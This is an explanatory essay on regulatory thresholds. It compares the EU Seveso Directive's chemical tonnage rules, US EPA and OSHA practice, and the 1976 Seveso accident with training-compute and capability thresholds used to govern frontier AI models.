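# Measurable hazard proxies in industrial regulation and capability thresholds for AI

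## What does a regulatory threshold measure, and what does it decide?

A regulatory threshold is a rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and makes legal duties depend on the result. Such rules are common. In the United States, a bank with $250 billion or more in assets faces closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, and a business with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue is exempt from certain record-keeping duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives both examples and adds that, as of January 2025, lawmakers had based AI thresholds mainly on the amount of computation used to train a model.

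Regulators have had longer to choose what to measure in industrial safety than in AI. For chemical sites, they usually measure the weight of a dangerous substance in tonnes. Two cases illustrate the difference. One is a store of chlorine, a toxic gas that industry keeps as a liquid under pressure. The other is an AI model that a developer has just finished training but has not yet released.

### Hazard, risk and proxy

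The chlorine is a hazard, meaning something with the potential to cause harm, even if the tank never leaks. Risk is the likelihood of harm of a given severity, and it depends on more than the chlorine, including the state of the valves, the gas detectors, and the number of people living downwind. *Hazard and Risk*, a guide from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA), illustrates the difference with water on a floor. A barrier that keeps people out of the room reduces the risk to very little without removing the hazard.

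The two fields define hazard and risk in much the same way. The European Union's law on major chemical accidents, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as the Seveso Directive, defines a hazard as an intrinsic property of a substance or physical situation, and risk as the likelihood of a specific effect within a given period or in given circumstances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity.

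The two cases differ in how people identify the hazard. Chlorine is already known to be toxic, so nobody has to test a particular tank to find out. An AI model's hazard lies in what it can do, such as giving useful help with a cyberattack, and the developer has to look for that ability. The risk then depends on who gets access to the model, what safeguards are in place and how well society can absorb an attack.

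Risk is hard to measure, so regulators often measure a proxy for it instead. Tonnes of chlorine are a proxy for the harm a release could do, and training compute is a more distant proxy for the harm an AI model could do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) links compute to risk in three steps. More compute goes with fewer errors on the training task, fewer errors with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each link is a correlation with exceptions. Distance alone does not disqualify a proxy, though. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) opposes compute thresholds because it objects to compute as the proxy, while acknowledging that the law uses proxies all the time.

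### How developers build a model

A general-purpose AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, software then repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes on that data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad but unrefined abilities.

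Next, in post-training, developers train the base model further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Then they connect the model to other software, such as web search, content filters or programs that let it carry out a task in many steps. At release, or deployment, they may keep the system for their own staff, sell access to it over the internet, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Developers who keep control of a system usually continue to update it.

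Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, regardless of how fast they are performed. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares it to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its full rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵. Reaching it would take about 53,000 of those chips a week, and longer in practice, since chips rarely run at full speed.

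A trained model is less fixed than a full tank of chlorine, because its capabilities can keep changing after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training and similar enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Many recent models also perform better when given more compute at the time of use, which the training total doesn't include.

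### Who is covered, and what is safe enough

A regulatory threshold can be a trigger, which brings a site, company or model under a set of duties, or an acceptance criterion, which determines whether a covered activity is safe enough to go ahead. "Over the threshold" can refer to either, which causes a good deal of confusion.

The tonnage thresholds in the European Union's Seveso directive determine which duties an operator has. For the most acutely toxic category of substances, the lower tier begins at 5 tonnes and the upper tier at 20. An operator who reaches the lower tier must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. In the upper tier, the operator must also produce a safety report that identifies possible accidents and shows that the necessary measures are in place. The 20-tonne threshold doesn't mark the point at which a site becomes unsafe, because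 safety also depends on how well the site is run and maintained, and even a site with 4 tonnes may have a corroded valve.

Regulators use other instruments, often a limit on calculated risk, to judge whether a site is safe enough. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of British nuclear plants, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, many industries require the operator to cut risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It takes a long chain of engineering analysis to get from a quantity of material in tonnes to a yearly risk of death.

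AI law uses training compute the way industrial regulation uses tonnes. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, and assess and reduce its risks. Some duties in California's 2025 law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) also depend on the developer's revenue. Neither compute nor revenue shows whether a model is fit for release. Koessler and colleagues argue that compute is too crude a proxy for that decision and should be used only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

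The closer look happens largely under safety frameworks, which are documents in which developers set out what they will do when their models reach certain levels of dangerous ability. Each of those levels is a capability threshold, such as the point at which a model could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published such documents by 2024, and at that year's AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to setting thresholds for intolerable risk.

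Capability thresholds partly serve both purposes. Crossing one triggers additional safeguards, much as 20 tonnes triggers a safety report. But the threshold also helps to decide whether the developer may proceed. As Koessler and colleagues describe it, the activity goes ahead if the model is below the threshold, or if it is above and adequate safeguards are in place. The threshold is therefore also an acceptance criterion, but one based on the model's abilities that leaves out the likelihood of harm. The developer usually sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the result. The nearest equivalent at the chlorine store would be an operator who chose the tonnage that required a safety report and then approved the report. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no established mechanism exists for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before release.

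### Four tests for a proxy

Heim and Koessler list six features that make training compute useful to regulators, and Bommasani and colleagues list three considerations for choosing any threshold. Four tests cover much of both lists: whether anyone can measure the proxy before the danger exists, whether an outsider can check it, whether it tracks harm, and whether it is hard to manipulate without also reducing the danger.

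Timing matters because a duty cannot affect work that is already finished. The owner of a new chlorine store knows the capacity of the tanks before anyone fills them, so the European Union directive counts the "anticipated" presence of a substance as well as its actual presence. It also requires notice a reasonable time before construction or operation begins. Developers can likewise estimate training compute before they start, because large runs are expensive and they plan them in detail. Capability cannot be tested until a model exists, and the number of users is known only after deployment. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, nobody can expect a developer to have handled its training data in a certain way if it learns only after deployment that the rule applied.

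An inspector can easily check the chlorine store by reading the gauges and comparing them with delivery records. For compute, Heim and Koessler suggest checking with the companies that rent out chips, which can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model or its data. This works less well for developers that train on their own hardware. Without any outside check, firms may conclude that a rule does not apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite New York, where regulated firms judged for themselves whether they were covered and very few reported anything.

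Tonnage tracks harm better than compute in one respect, because it physically limits the size of a release. A store with 2 tonnes of chlorine cannot release 20. However, the same tank counts the same in a desert as beside a school. Compute does not set a similar limit on what a model can do. A developer with a better training method can get more ability from the same number of operations, and what a model can do in the world also depends on the tools and users around it. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) finds three positions in the literature: some researchers would keep compute thresholds if regulators design them well, some would drop them as poor proxies for risk, and some would use them only together with measures closer to the danger.

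Manipulating a measure to stay under a threshold can also reduce the hazard. An operator who cuts the chlorine stock from 25 tonnes to 4 to leave the regime also shrinks the worst possible release. But if the operator keeps less in the tanks and brings in more by lorry, some of the danger has only moved to the road, and the directive does not cover road transport outside the site. For compute, Heim and Koessler argue that evasion is mostly self-defeating, because with the same methods, less training produces a weaker and therefore less risky model. Ball and Ramakrishnan see more room for manipulation in how compute is counted. It is unclear whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, or compute spent on a run that failed and had to restart from an earlier point. A developer could settle such questions in whatever way kept its model just under the threshold,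 without changing the model.

Capability is closer to the harm than other proxies, but it may also be the easiest to manipulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law that applied only to models with known dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to investigate. A developer can keep a dangerous ability off the record by testing less, whereas a chlorine operator can't reduce the amount in a tank by not measuring it.

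### Two kinds of error

Any threshold set on a proxy will misclassify some cases. It will miss some dangerous ones (false negatives), such as a badly kept chlorine store in the middle of a town that holds just under the lower-tier threshold, and catch some that pose little danger (false positives). The Seveso Directive has a procedure for one kind of false positive. If the European Commission finds that a listed substance cannot in practice cause a major accident, it may propose to exclude that substance from the directive.

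OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, may be a false negative. It could outperform many of the leading models of the day in coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that its training almost certainly fell short of the 10²⁶ operations specified in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. It is arguable whether o1-mini was dangerous enough to count as a false negative, but coding skill is relevant to cyberattacks, and the model's training compute gave no indication of that skill. False positives become more likely as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10²⁶ run cost about $70 million in 2024, and report that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. On that trend, the same run would cost about a quarter as much after four years, and a fixed threshold would cover developers well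 behind the leaders.

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The European threshold of 10²⁵ is a tenth of the 10²⁶ in a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded. In July 2024 the lower threshold already covered several models, while no developer had officially reported a model above the higher one. The lower threshold gave a wider margin of safety but also caught more models that might prove harmless. Reducing both errors at once requires a better proxy, or a further assessment of the cases that the first proxy identifies.

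How serious an error is depends on what the threshold decides. A false positive at the trigger leads to an unnecessary notification and safety assessment. A false negative is worse, although general duties such as liability for damage still apply. Heim and Koessler therefore want crude proxies to trigger only light, reversible duties, and better measurements to guide the burdensome, final decisions. The chlorine store already has this separation, since a wrong tonnage does not by itself certify the valves. A capability threshold offers less of this protection. If the developer's tests miss a dangerous ability, the model stays below the threshold, so it is both exempted from the additional safeguards and cleared for release.

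## How does the Seveso Directive decide which sites it covers?

On 10 July 1976, an industrial accident at Seveso, Italy, exposed thousands of people to a cloud of toxic dioxin. The first Seveso Directive took effect in 1982, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión remite a Polonia al TJUE por incumplir la Directiva Seveso* (2026). The current one, Directive 2012/18/EU, is the third. To find out whether it applies, an operator classifies each dangerous substance on the site and looks up its qualifying quantity, the tonnage at which duties begin. The operator then compares the amount on site with that quantity, adding substances together if none reaches its qualifying quantity alone.

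### From a substance to a tonnage

Annex I of the European Union directive contains two lists. The first has 21 categories of hazard in four groups: hazards to health, physical hazards such as fire and explosion, hazards to the aquatic environment, and a few others, such as substances that give off flammable gas when they touch water. The second has 48 entries for named substances or families of substances. Most entries have one qualifying quantity for the lower tier and a higher one for the upper tier.

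| Category or named substance | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Acutely toxic, category 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Acutely toxic, category 2, or category 3 by inhalation | 50 | 200 |
| Flammable gases | 10 | 50 |
| Hazardous to aquatic life, most severe category | 100 | 200 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 50 | 200 |
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Methyl isocyanate | none | 0.15 |
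| Petrol and other petroleum products | 2,500 | 25,000 |

The categories depend on test results. For acute toxicity, the main measures are the LD50, the dose that kills half of a test population, and the LC50, the concentration in air that does the same over four hours. Companies must classify the chemicals they hold, so a chemical invented after 2012 still counts if it is toxic enough. The European threshold for AI training compute involves no such classification and is the same for every general-purpose model, whatever the developer trained it to do.

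Where a substance belongs to a category and also has its own entry, the thresholds in its own entry normally apply. Chlorine falls into acute toxicity category 2, which has thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes, but its own entry lowers these to 10 and 25. Petroleum products such as petrol typically belong to an environmental category that begins at 200 tonnes, but their own entry raises this to 2,500. The Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018) gives two reasons for the higher figure: the safety systems for petrol are highly standardised, and legislators wanted to exclude small petrol stations. The petrol threshold therefore reflects a judgement about risk as well as about the harm petrol can do.

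Some entries also distinguish between forms of one substance. Ammonium nitrate, which farmers use as fertiliser and which can explode, has four entries. The lower tier begins at 5,000 tonnes for certain compound fertilisers, but at 10 tonnes for reject material or fertiliser that fails a detonation test. For many flammable liquids, the category depends on the operating conditions. The lower tier begins at 5,000 tonnes in ordinary storage, at 50 tonnes where high pressure or temperature could create a major-accident hazard, and at 10 tonnes if the operator keeps the liquid above its boiling point.

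### What each tier brings

Lower-tier sites must submit a notification and have a prevention policy, and the public must be able to find out what each site does, which dangerous substances it holds and when it was last inspected. By default, inspectors visit lower-tier sites every three years and upper-tier sites every year, though authorities may set a different programme if they have systematically appraised the hazards.

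In addition to the safety report, upper-tier operators must give the authorities the information needed for an external emergency plan, which covers the response beyond the site. The authorities must review and test that plan at least every three years. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) found that in 2022, 21% of existing external plans had not been tested for more than three years, which member states mostly attributed to the pandemic. People whom an accident could affect must also receive safety instructions without having to ask.

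The 27 member states had 11,059 covered establishments in 2022, according to the same report, up from 10,836 in the same countries in 2018. About 43% were upper-tier and 57% lower-tier. Germany had 34% of the total. The most common activities were power generation, supply and distribution (15%), fuel storage (11%), and wholesale and retail (9%).

Member states report every four years, and 2022 is the latest year with an exact total of covered sites. CDE Almería reported that the Commission was still giving a figure of about 11,000 in November 2026, when it referred Poland to the European Court of Justice. The tonnage thresholds are the same across the Union, but national law imposes the duties on operators. The Commission believed Poland had failed to write several of these duties into its law correctly, including the rules on what a safety report must contain and on public access to it.

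### Adding substances together

A site can hold many dangerous substances without reaching the qualifying quantity for any of them. The summation rule deals with this by adding up shares. The operator divides the quantity of each substance, q, by its qualifying quantity, Q, and adds the results:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

If the total reaches 1 with the lower-tier quantities, the site is at least lower-tier. If it also reaches 1 with the upper-tier quantities, the site is upper-tier.

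For example, a site might hold 6 tonnes of chlorine and 20 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia, both toxic gases. Each amount is below its lower-tier quantity, which is 10 tonnes for chlorine and 50 tonnes for ammonia. Together they give 6/10 + 20/50 = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, which is just enough to put the site in the lower tier. The upper-tier sum is only 6/25 + 20/200 = 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.34, so the site is not upper-tier. With one tonne less of ammonia, the lower-tier sum would be 0.98 and the directive would not apply.

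Operators run the calculation three times, once each for health, physical and environmental hazards, and the directive covers the site if any total reaches 1. They don't add the three totals together. Suppose a site holds 45 tonnes of a category 2 poison that does not burn and 9 tonnes of a flammable gas that is not toxic, and neither harms aquatic life. The site scores 0.9 for health hazards and 0.9 for physical hazards, so the directive does not cover it, even though a fire in the gas store might burst the tank of poison. Operators leave the fourth group of categories, the "other" hazards, out of these sums.

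A substance with more than one kind of hazard counts toward more than one sum. Chlorine, for example, is toxic to breathe and very toxic to aquatic life. In an example from the Seveso Expert Group, a site holds x tonnes of chlorine, y tonnes of other category 2 poisons and z tonnes of other substances in the most severe aquatic category. The lower-tier sums are x/10 + y/50 for health and x/10 + z/100 for the environment. Both sums use chlorine's own threshold of 10 tonnes instead of the category thresholds.

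The same substance can also appear several times in one sum. The group considers a site with 5,000 tonnes of the solvent o-xylene at ordinary temperature, 10 tonnes under raised pressure and temperature, and 5 tonnes above its boiling point, and treats these as three different substances. The lower-tier sum is 5,000/5,000 + 10/50 + 5/10 = 1.7, and the upper-tier sum is 0.25. If the strictest quantities, those for the 5 tonnes above boiling point, applied to the whole stock, the site would exceed the upper-tier quantity about a hundredfold.

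Under the 2% rule, an operator may leave out an amount of no more than 2% of the qualifying quantity if it is in a place where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. For chlorine in the lower tier, 2% is 200 kilograms. The Expert Group allows this for an isolated quantity even if the operator has more of the same substance somewhere else. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the British version of the rules, adds in its *FAQs by Regulation* that an operator gains nothing by dividing a stock among small vessels, because the total counts. Together, these answers seem to let an operator ignore one remote cylinder but not a whole stock split into remote cylinders, and neither body draws a line between the two cases. HSE also sets no minimum separation distance. The operator has to assess the risk by looking at the substances, the possible accidents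 and the safeguards, which requires some of the judgement that the tonnages are meant to avoid.

The exemption affects only whether the directive applies. Once a site is in the upper tier, its operator must also mention the small quantities in the safety report and explain why they pose no major-accident hazard.

### Which tonnes count

The quantity in these sums is the most that is present, or likely to be present, at any one time. An average would be lower and easier to manipulate. A store that usually has 8 tonnes of chlorine but has 12 tonnes for two weeks each summer is over the lower-tier threshold. The Seveso Expert Group confirms that the directive does not exempt short periods, even those under six months. It also suggests that a site which temporarily drops below the threshold may prefer to keep complying so that it doesn't have to resubmit its notification and safety report. The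 group's answers are not legally binding, since only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

Countries differ in how operators establish the maximum quantity. Some may use the quantity an operator expects to hold, others the capacity of the tanks or the quantity a permit allows. A 12-tonne chlorine tank that never holds more than 9 tonnes could be covered if the country counts capacity and exempt if it counts the expected quantity. Tonnage is therefore slightly less objective than it looks, although all three figures are available before the operator fills the tank.

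Storage during transport causes a similar difficulty, because the directive excludes necessary intermediate storage outside covered sites. The Expert Group considers a warehouse that holds 20 tonnes of category 1 poisons, where the operator claims that 16 tonnes are only in transit. Excluding those 16 tonnes would put the warehouse below the lower-tier threshold. The group rejects the claim because the building exists to store dangerous goods and continuously holds 20 tonnes, enough for the upper tier. Fuel in the tanks of parked aircraft does not count towards an airport's total, but kerosene in the airport's storage tanks and distribution pipes does. Operators must also count dangerous substances that could foreseeably form when a process goes out of control, and these amounts are much harder to calculate.

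### Where the tonnages came from

Toxicity tests can rank substances by danger, but they don't determine how many tonnes of each should bring a site under the law. The Government of Canada's *Rationale for list of regulated substances under Canadian Environmental Protection Act* describes a method that Canada took from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under the method's principle of "equivalence of harm", the threshold quantities of different substances should be able to do the same degree of harm.

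For toxic substances, the method starts from the highest concentration in air that a person could escape from within 30 minutes without lasting injury or symptoms that hinder escape. If no published figure exists, regulators estimate it from animal tests, for example as a tenth of the LC50. They then calculate an index, V, of how readily the substance becomes airborne. A gas has a V of 1. For a liquid, V = 1.6 × M^0.67 / (T + 273), where M is the molecular weight and T is the boiling point in degrees Celsius. A liquid with a molecular weight of 100 that boils at 100°C has a V of about 0.09, so the method treats it as becoming airborne less than a tenth as readily as a gas.

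Dividing the dangerous concentration by V gives a ranking factor, which is lowest for substances that are both very toxic and quick to spread. The EPA sorted the factors into bands and gave each band a threshold in round numbers of pounds. Factors below 0.01 got 500 pounds (0.23 tonnes), and factors of 10 or more got 20,000 pounds (9.1 tonnes). Both figures came from ordinary industrial practice: 500 pounds is about the contents of a drum, and 20,000 pounds is a typical handling quantity. The thresholds rise with the ranking factor but much less steeply, since factors in the lowest and highest bands differ at least a thousandfold and their thresholds only fortyfold.

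The EPA relied more on modelled accidents when it set thresholds for fire and explosion hazards. It judged that the greatest threat from flammable substances was a vapour cloud explosion. Historically, these explosions were unlikely with less than 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of a substance, and an explosion of that amount could kill people 100 metres away. The EPA used 10,000 pounds as the threshold for all 62 flammable gases and volatile liquids on its list. For explosives, it worked backwards from a blast wave of 3 pounds per square inch at 100 metres, enough to damage buildings seriously, to a threshold of 5,000 pounds (2.27 tonnes). The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the weight, so eight times as much explosive only doubles the distance.

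The EPA also tried to model how toxic clouds would spread. The resulting threshold differed by a factor of about 100 depending on whether the modellers assumed moderate or extreme weather and surroundings. The agency kept the simpler ranking because a threshold that depends so heavily on those assumptions may have little to do with any real release.

The Seveso quantities were instead "the result of negotiations between Competent Authorities", meaning the national regulators, according to the Government of Canada. That remark concerns the previous directive, but many of that directive's figures, including those for chlorine, are still in force. The figures are consistent with negotiation. In the lower tier, one tonne of chlorine counts as much as five tonnes of ammonia, and in the upper tier as much as eight. If the tonnages measured only the relative danger of the two gases, the ratio would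 be the same in both tiers. European figures also differ from American ones. European duties for liquefied flammable gases such as LPG begin at 50 tonnes, about eleven times the American figure for flammable gases.

The negotiations reopened when the European Union changed the way it classifies chemicals. Under the old system, Seveso covered two grades of acute toxicity, "very toxic" and "toxic", but not a third, "harmful". The new system, which follows a United Nations scheme, has four categories with different boundaries. The thresholds for very toxic substances, 5 and 20 tonnes, were applied to category 1, and those for toxic substances, 50 and 200 tonnes, were applied to category 2. Category 3 was harder to place because it included some substances from the old "toxic" grade and some from the "harmful" one. Negotiators had to decide whether to cover it, and whether to distinguish between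 substances that are dangerous to swallow, touch or breathe.

Wilday, Fraser and colleagues compared the options for the British government in *Estimating possible impact of the Seveso III Directive for the UK*, by how many sites each would add or remove. They had adequate data for 188 of about 940 British sites and scaled up from those. Leaving category 3 out altogether would have removed 22 sites. The Commission's original proposal, which counted category 3 substances that are dangerous to touch or breathe, would have added about 25. The final text counts only those that are dangerous to breathe, which by the same estimate would have added about 15.

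Negotiators then reduced the effect further by naming some substances and giving them higher thresholds. Methyl acrylate, a flammable liquid used to make plastics, normally has thresholds of 500 and 2,000 tonnes, ten times those for its toxicity category. After accounting for the named substances and better toxicity data, Wilday and colleagues expected a net change of between 14 fewer British sites and 4 more.

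Those estimates are rough, because the researchers relied on manufacturers' safety data sheets, and more than half of the substances they flagged dropped out when a toxicologist checked them. The European working group wanted to maintain the existing protection while changing the directive's scope as little as possible, so negotiators judged a tonnage partly by how many sites it would cover. That is a reasonable way to run a law that thousands of firms already obey, but it means that a threshold of 50 or 500 tonnes reflects the aim of keeping coverage stable as well as the hazards of the substance.

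A site can also cross a threshold because a substance it holds is reclassified, even if its stock stays the same. In 2013 a committee of the European Chemicals Agency backed putting nitric acid in acute toxicity category 1. Trade associations and companies told the British researchers Wilday and colleagues that this could bring 40 to 80 sites under the rules for the first time. The researchers doubted that toxic vapour from the more dilute acid could cause a major accident, and suggested the acid as a test case for the procedure that removes harmless entries from the directive's scope. HSE gives operators more time to prepare safety reports and emergency plans when they change tier because of reclassification than when they change tier because of their own stock changes.

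### What a tonnage leaves out

The EPA considered adjusting its thresholds for population density, sensitive ecosystems, safety devices and handling conditions, but decided against it. The Government of Canada explains that chlorine and ammonia have too many uses for a national threshold to reflect them all, and that a chemical keeps its intrinsic hazard even in unusual uses. The EPA does not regard its thresholds as safe levels, and says that no safe level can be determined.

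The harm done by a given weight of chemical can vary widely with the weather, the height of the leak, and the pressure and temperature at which the chemical escapes. The Seveso categories for flammable liquids account for pressure and temperature, as the o-xylene case shows, but the chlorine entry does not. Ten tonnes of chlorine count the same in one large tank as in many small cylinders, although a single cylinder that fails can release only what it holds. The sum also does not account for the site's neighbours or the quality of its management.

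Once a site's tonnage brings it under the directive, the directive does take some of these factors into account. The upper-tier safety report has to cover safety management. According to the European Commission, authorities that depart from the standard inspection intervals must consider each site's compliance record and its potential effects on health and the environment. The directive requires none of this at a site just below the lower-tier threshold, where some operators may have chosen to stay, so authorities have to rely on other safety law there.

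## What if a dangerous substance forms only when a process goes wrong?

The Seveso accident happened at the ICMESA factory in the neighbouring town of Meda. The factory made trichlorophenol, which is used to make disinfectants and weedkillers, by heating a chlorinated benzene compound with caustic soda in a solvent. It kept no stock of dioxin. At the normal temperature the reaction produced only traces of dioxin, but an overheated batch could produce far more.

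On the morning of Saturday 10 July 1976, workers stopped for the weekend with a batch unfinished. They turned off the heating and the stirrer and left the liquid at about 158°C. Chemists then believed that the mixture could not run away (heat itself faster and faster) below about 230°C, but later laboratory tests found that it begins to release heat slowly at about 180°C. The usual explanation for the runaway is that the upper wall of the reactor, still very hot from steam heating, warmed the surface of the unstirred liquid. More than six hours after the workers left, the pressure burst a safety disc, and a cloud containing dioxin escaped through a vent in the roof. Nearly 200 people, most of them children, developed chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease, and the authorities evacuated more than 700 residents.

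An inspector checking the stocks that morning would have found solvent, caustic soda, chlorinated chemicals and at most a trace of dioxin. The danger was still foreseeable, because runaway reactions at trichlorophenol plants in the United States, West Germany and Britain had already exposed workers to dioxin.

### Counting what could form

The current European Union directive defines the "presence of dangerous substances" to include actual and anticipated stocks, as well as substances "which it is reasonable to foresee may be generated during loss of control" of a process, including storage. The directive can therefore cover a site because of a chemical that the site has never held and would produce only if something went wrong.

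To apply the definition, an operator first lists the ways staff could lose control, such as a cooling failure, a fire or a delivery into the wrong tank. For each one, the operator works out what the materials on site would turn into and how much of each product could form. The ingredients limit that amount, because a chemical reaction only rearranges existing atoms. The operator then compares the products with the qualifying quantities, as they would for stored chemicals.

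Suppose a water-treatment works stores 90 tonnes of bleach, containing 12% sodium hypochlorite by weight, in one tank and takes deliveries of hydrochloric acid. If a driver pumps acid into the bleach tank by mistake, the mixture gives off chlorine. The tank contains 10.8 tonnes of hypochlorite, and each tonne can yield about 0.95 tonnes of chlorine, so at most about 10.3 tonnes could form. That is just over chlorine's lower-tier quantity of 10 tonnes. But producing that much would take about 33 tonnes of acid at a typical strength of 32%. If the acid arrives in 20-tonne loads, one mistaken delivery could produce at most about 6.2 tonnes of chlorine, which is below the threshold. The result depends on whether one or two mistaken deliveries are reasonably foreseeable, and the directive doesn't specify how probable an event must be to count as foreseeable.

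The directive sets a much lower threshold for dioxins, which it groups with the related furans. Their single qualifying quantity is 0.001 tonnes, or 1 kilogram, and reaching it puts a site straight into the upper tier. For chlorine, the upper tier begins at 25 tonnes. The kilogram refers to TCDD, the most toxic dioxin and the one released in 1976, and operators convert amounts of weaker dioxins into an equivalent weight of TCDD. If they need to count dioxins together with other substances under the summation rule, the Seveso Expert Group tells them to look up each compound's classification, since the family has no single hazard category.

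It is very hard to predict whether a process that goes wrong will form a kilogram of dioxin. In a reactor that holds 7 tonnes, a kilogram is one part in 7,000, and the yield depends on how hot the mixture gets and for how long. Estimates of the dioxin released in 1976 range from a few hundred grams to tens of kilograms, even though investigators could sample the soil afterwards. An operator has to estimate the amount before an accident, without such samples.

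### Why reactivity is hard to put on a list

The directive's definition covers whatever could foreseeably form, but American federal regulators have relied more on lists of the chemicals a site starts with. *Process Safety Management and Prevention of Major Chemical Accidents* (2013), from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), explains which chemical processes the agency's main accident-prevention standard covers. The standard applies to any process involving a threshold quantity of any of 137 listed chemicals, or at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of a flammable gas or liquid, with some exceptions. The list includes a number of highly reactive chemicals but omits many others.

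A 2002 study by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) identified 167 serious accidents involving uncontrolled reactions between January 1980 and June 2001. The accidents killed 108 people. More than half involved chemicals that neither OSHA's process safety rules nor those of the Environmental Protection Agency covered, which suggests that the lists in those rules are a poor way to find reactive hazards. The board drew on incomplete records, so its count of accidents is probably too low. The study also cannot establish how many of the accidents the rules would have prevented, since accidents happened at covered plants too.

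In 1995, an explosion at Napp Technologies in Lodi, New Jersey, killed five workers, one of the accidents that prompted calls for reform. OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency concluded that the most likely cause was an uncontrolled reaction between water, aluminium powder and sodium hydrosulfite, a bleaching agent. On a standard American 0-to-4 scale of instability, aluminium powder rates 1 and sodium hydrosulfite 2. According to OSHA, both are relatively stable, but mixing them with water causes an extremely hazardous reaction. A regulator could set a threshold for each chemical and still miss the danger of combining them.

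Temperature and scale also matter. A reacting liquid generates heat throughout its volume but loses it mainly through its surface. If a vessel doubles in height and width, the liquid generates eight times as much heat, but its cooling surface grows only fourfold. A mixture that stays cool in a laboratory flask can therefore heat up uncontrollably in a large tank. Stirring, cooling and time also affect the outcome, as they did in 1976. A chemical's reactivity thus depends on the conditions it is under. The Seveso thresholds for flammable liquids take some conditions into account, and the Seveso Expert Group advises operators to assume the worst conditions where pressure and temperature fluctuate. However, the directive has no comparable scale for every pair of chemicals that might come into contact.

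The CSB recommended that OSHA's standard also cover chemicals with certain highly reactive properties, as it already covered flammable ones. The proposal would have given companies some freedom in how they assessed the hazard. The board warned that a proper assessment would need specialists in reactive chemistry.

New Jersey has gone further than the federal government. Its rules list individual reactive substances and also "functional groups", arrangements of atoms that research and past accidents have linked to violent reactions. A company that intentionally mixes chemicals has to check whether any of them contains a listed group. If one does, the company works out how much heat the reaction would release, and that amount determines the threshold quantity. This method reflects the actual hazard much better than a list of names does. But because it applies to intentional mixtures, it may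 miss chemicals that mix only because of a leak.

Federal reform made little progress. Labour unions petitioned OSHA after the Napp explosion, and in 2000 the agency put a possible rule on reactive chemicals on its agenda, but removed it in 2002. The unions petitioned again in 2003. In April 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, that the federal standard did not cover, killing at least 15 people, most of them firefighters. When OSHA asked for public comments on reactive chemicals later that year, its list of chemicals had not changed since 1992.

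### The dispute over battery sites

Large battery sites have raised the same problem for European and British law. These sites store electricity for the grid in units the size of shipping containers, packed with lithium-ion cells. A cell that overheats can enter thermal runaway, in which its own reactions keep heating it, and can set off the cells beside it. The cells contain fluorine, and in a fire some of it can form hydrogen fluoride, a gas that burns the skin and lungs. The site holds no stock of hydrogen fluoride while the batteries work normally.

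Some objectors to new battery sites argue that the gas brings the sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH), the British version of the Seveso rules. Cox points out in a submission to the Planning Inspectorate, which examines applications for major energy projects in England, that COMAH applies to quantities that would be present if an operator lost control of a process. Hydrogen fluoride would count as a toxic gas, and hydrogen, methane, ethylene and carbon monoxide as flammable ones. Cox adds that runaway cells do not need oxygen from the air, and that they can release up to 20 times as much chemical energy as the electrical energy stored.

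Politicians have also raised the danger, though they don't necessarily want COMAH to apply. In a House of Commons debate in June 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Battery Energy Storage Sites* (2025), one speaker listed severely toxic gases, explosions and polluted watercourses among the problems facing firefighters. The speaker did not consider battery storage sites inherently unsafe. Most sites now use lithium iron phosphate cells, which are more stable than the nickel-based cells common in consumer products, although fires still occur.

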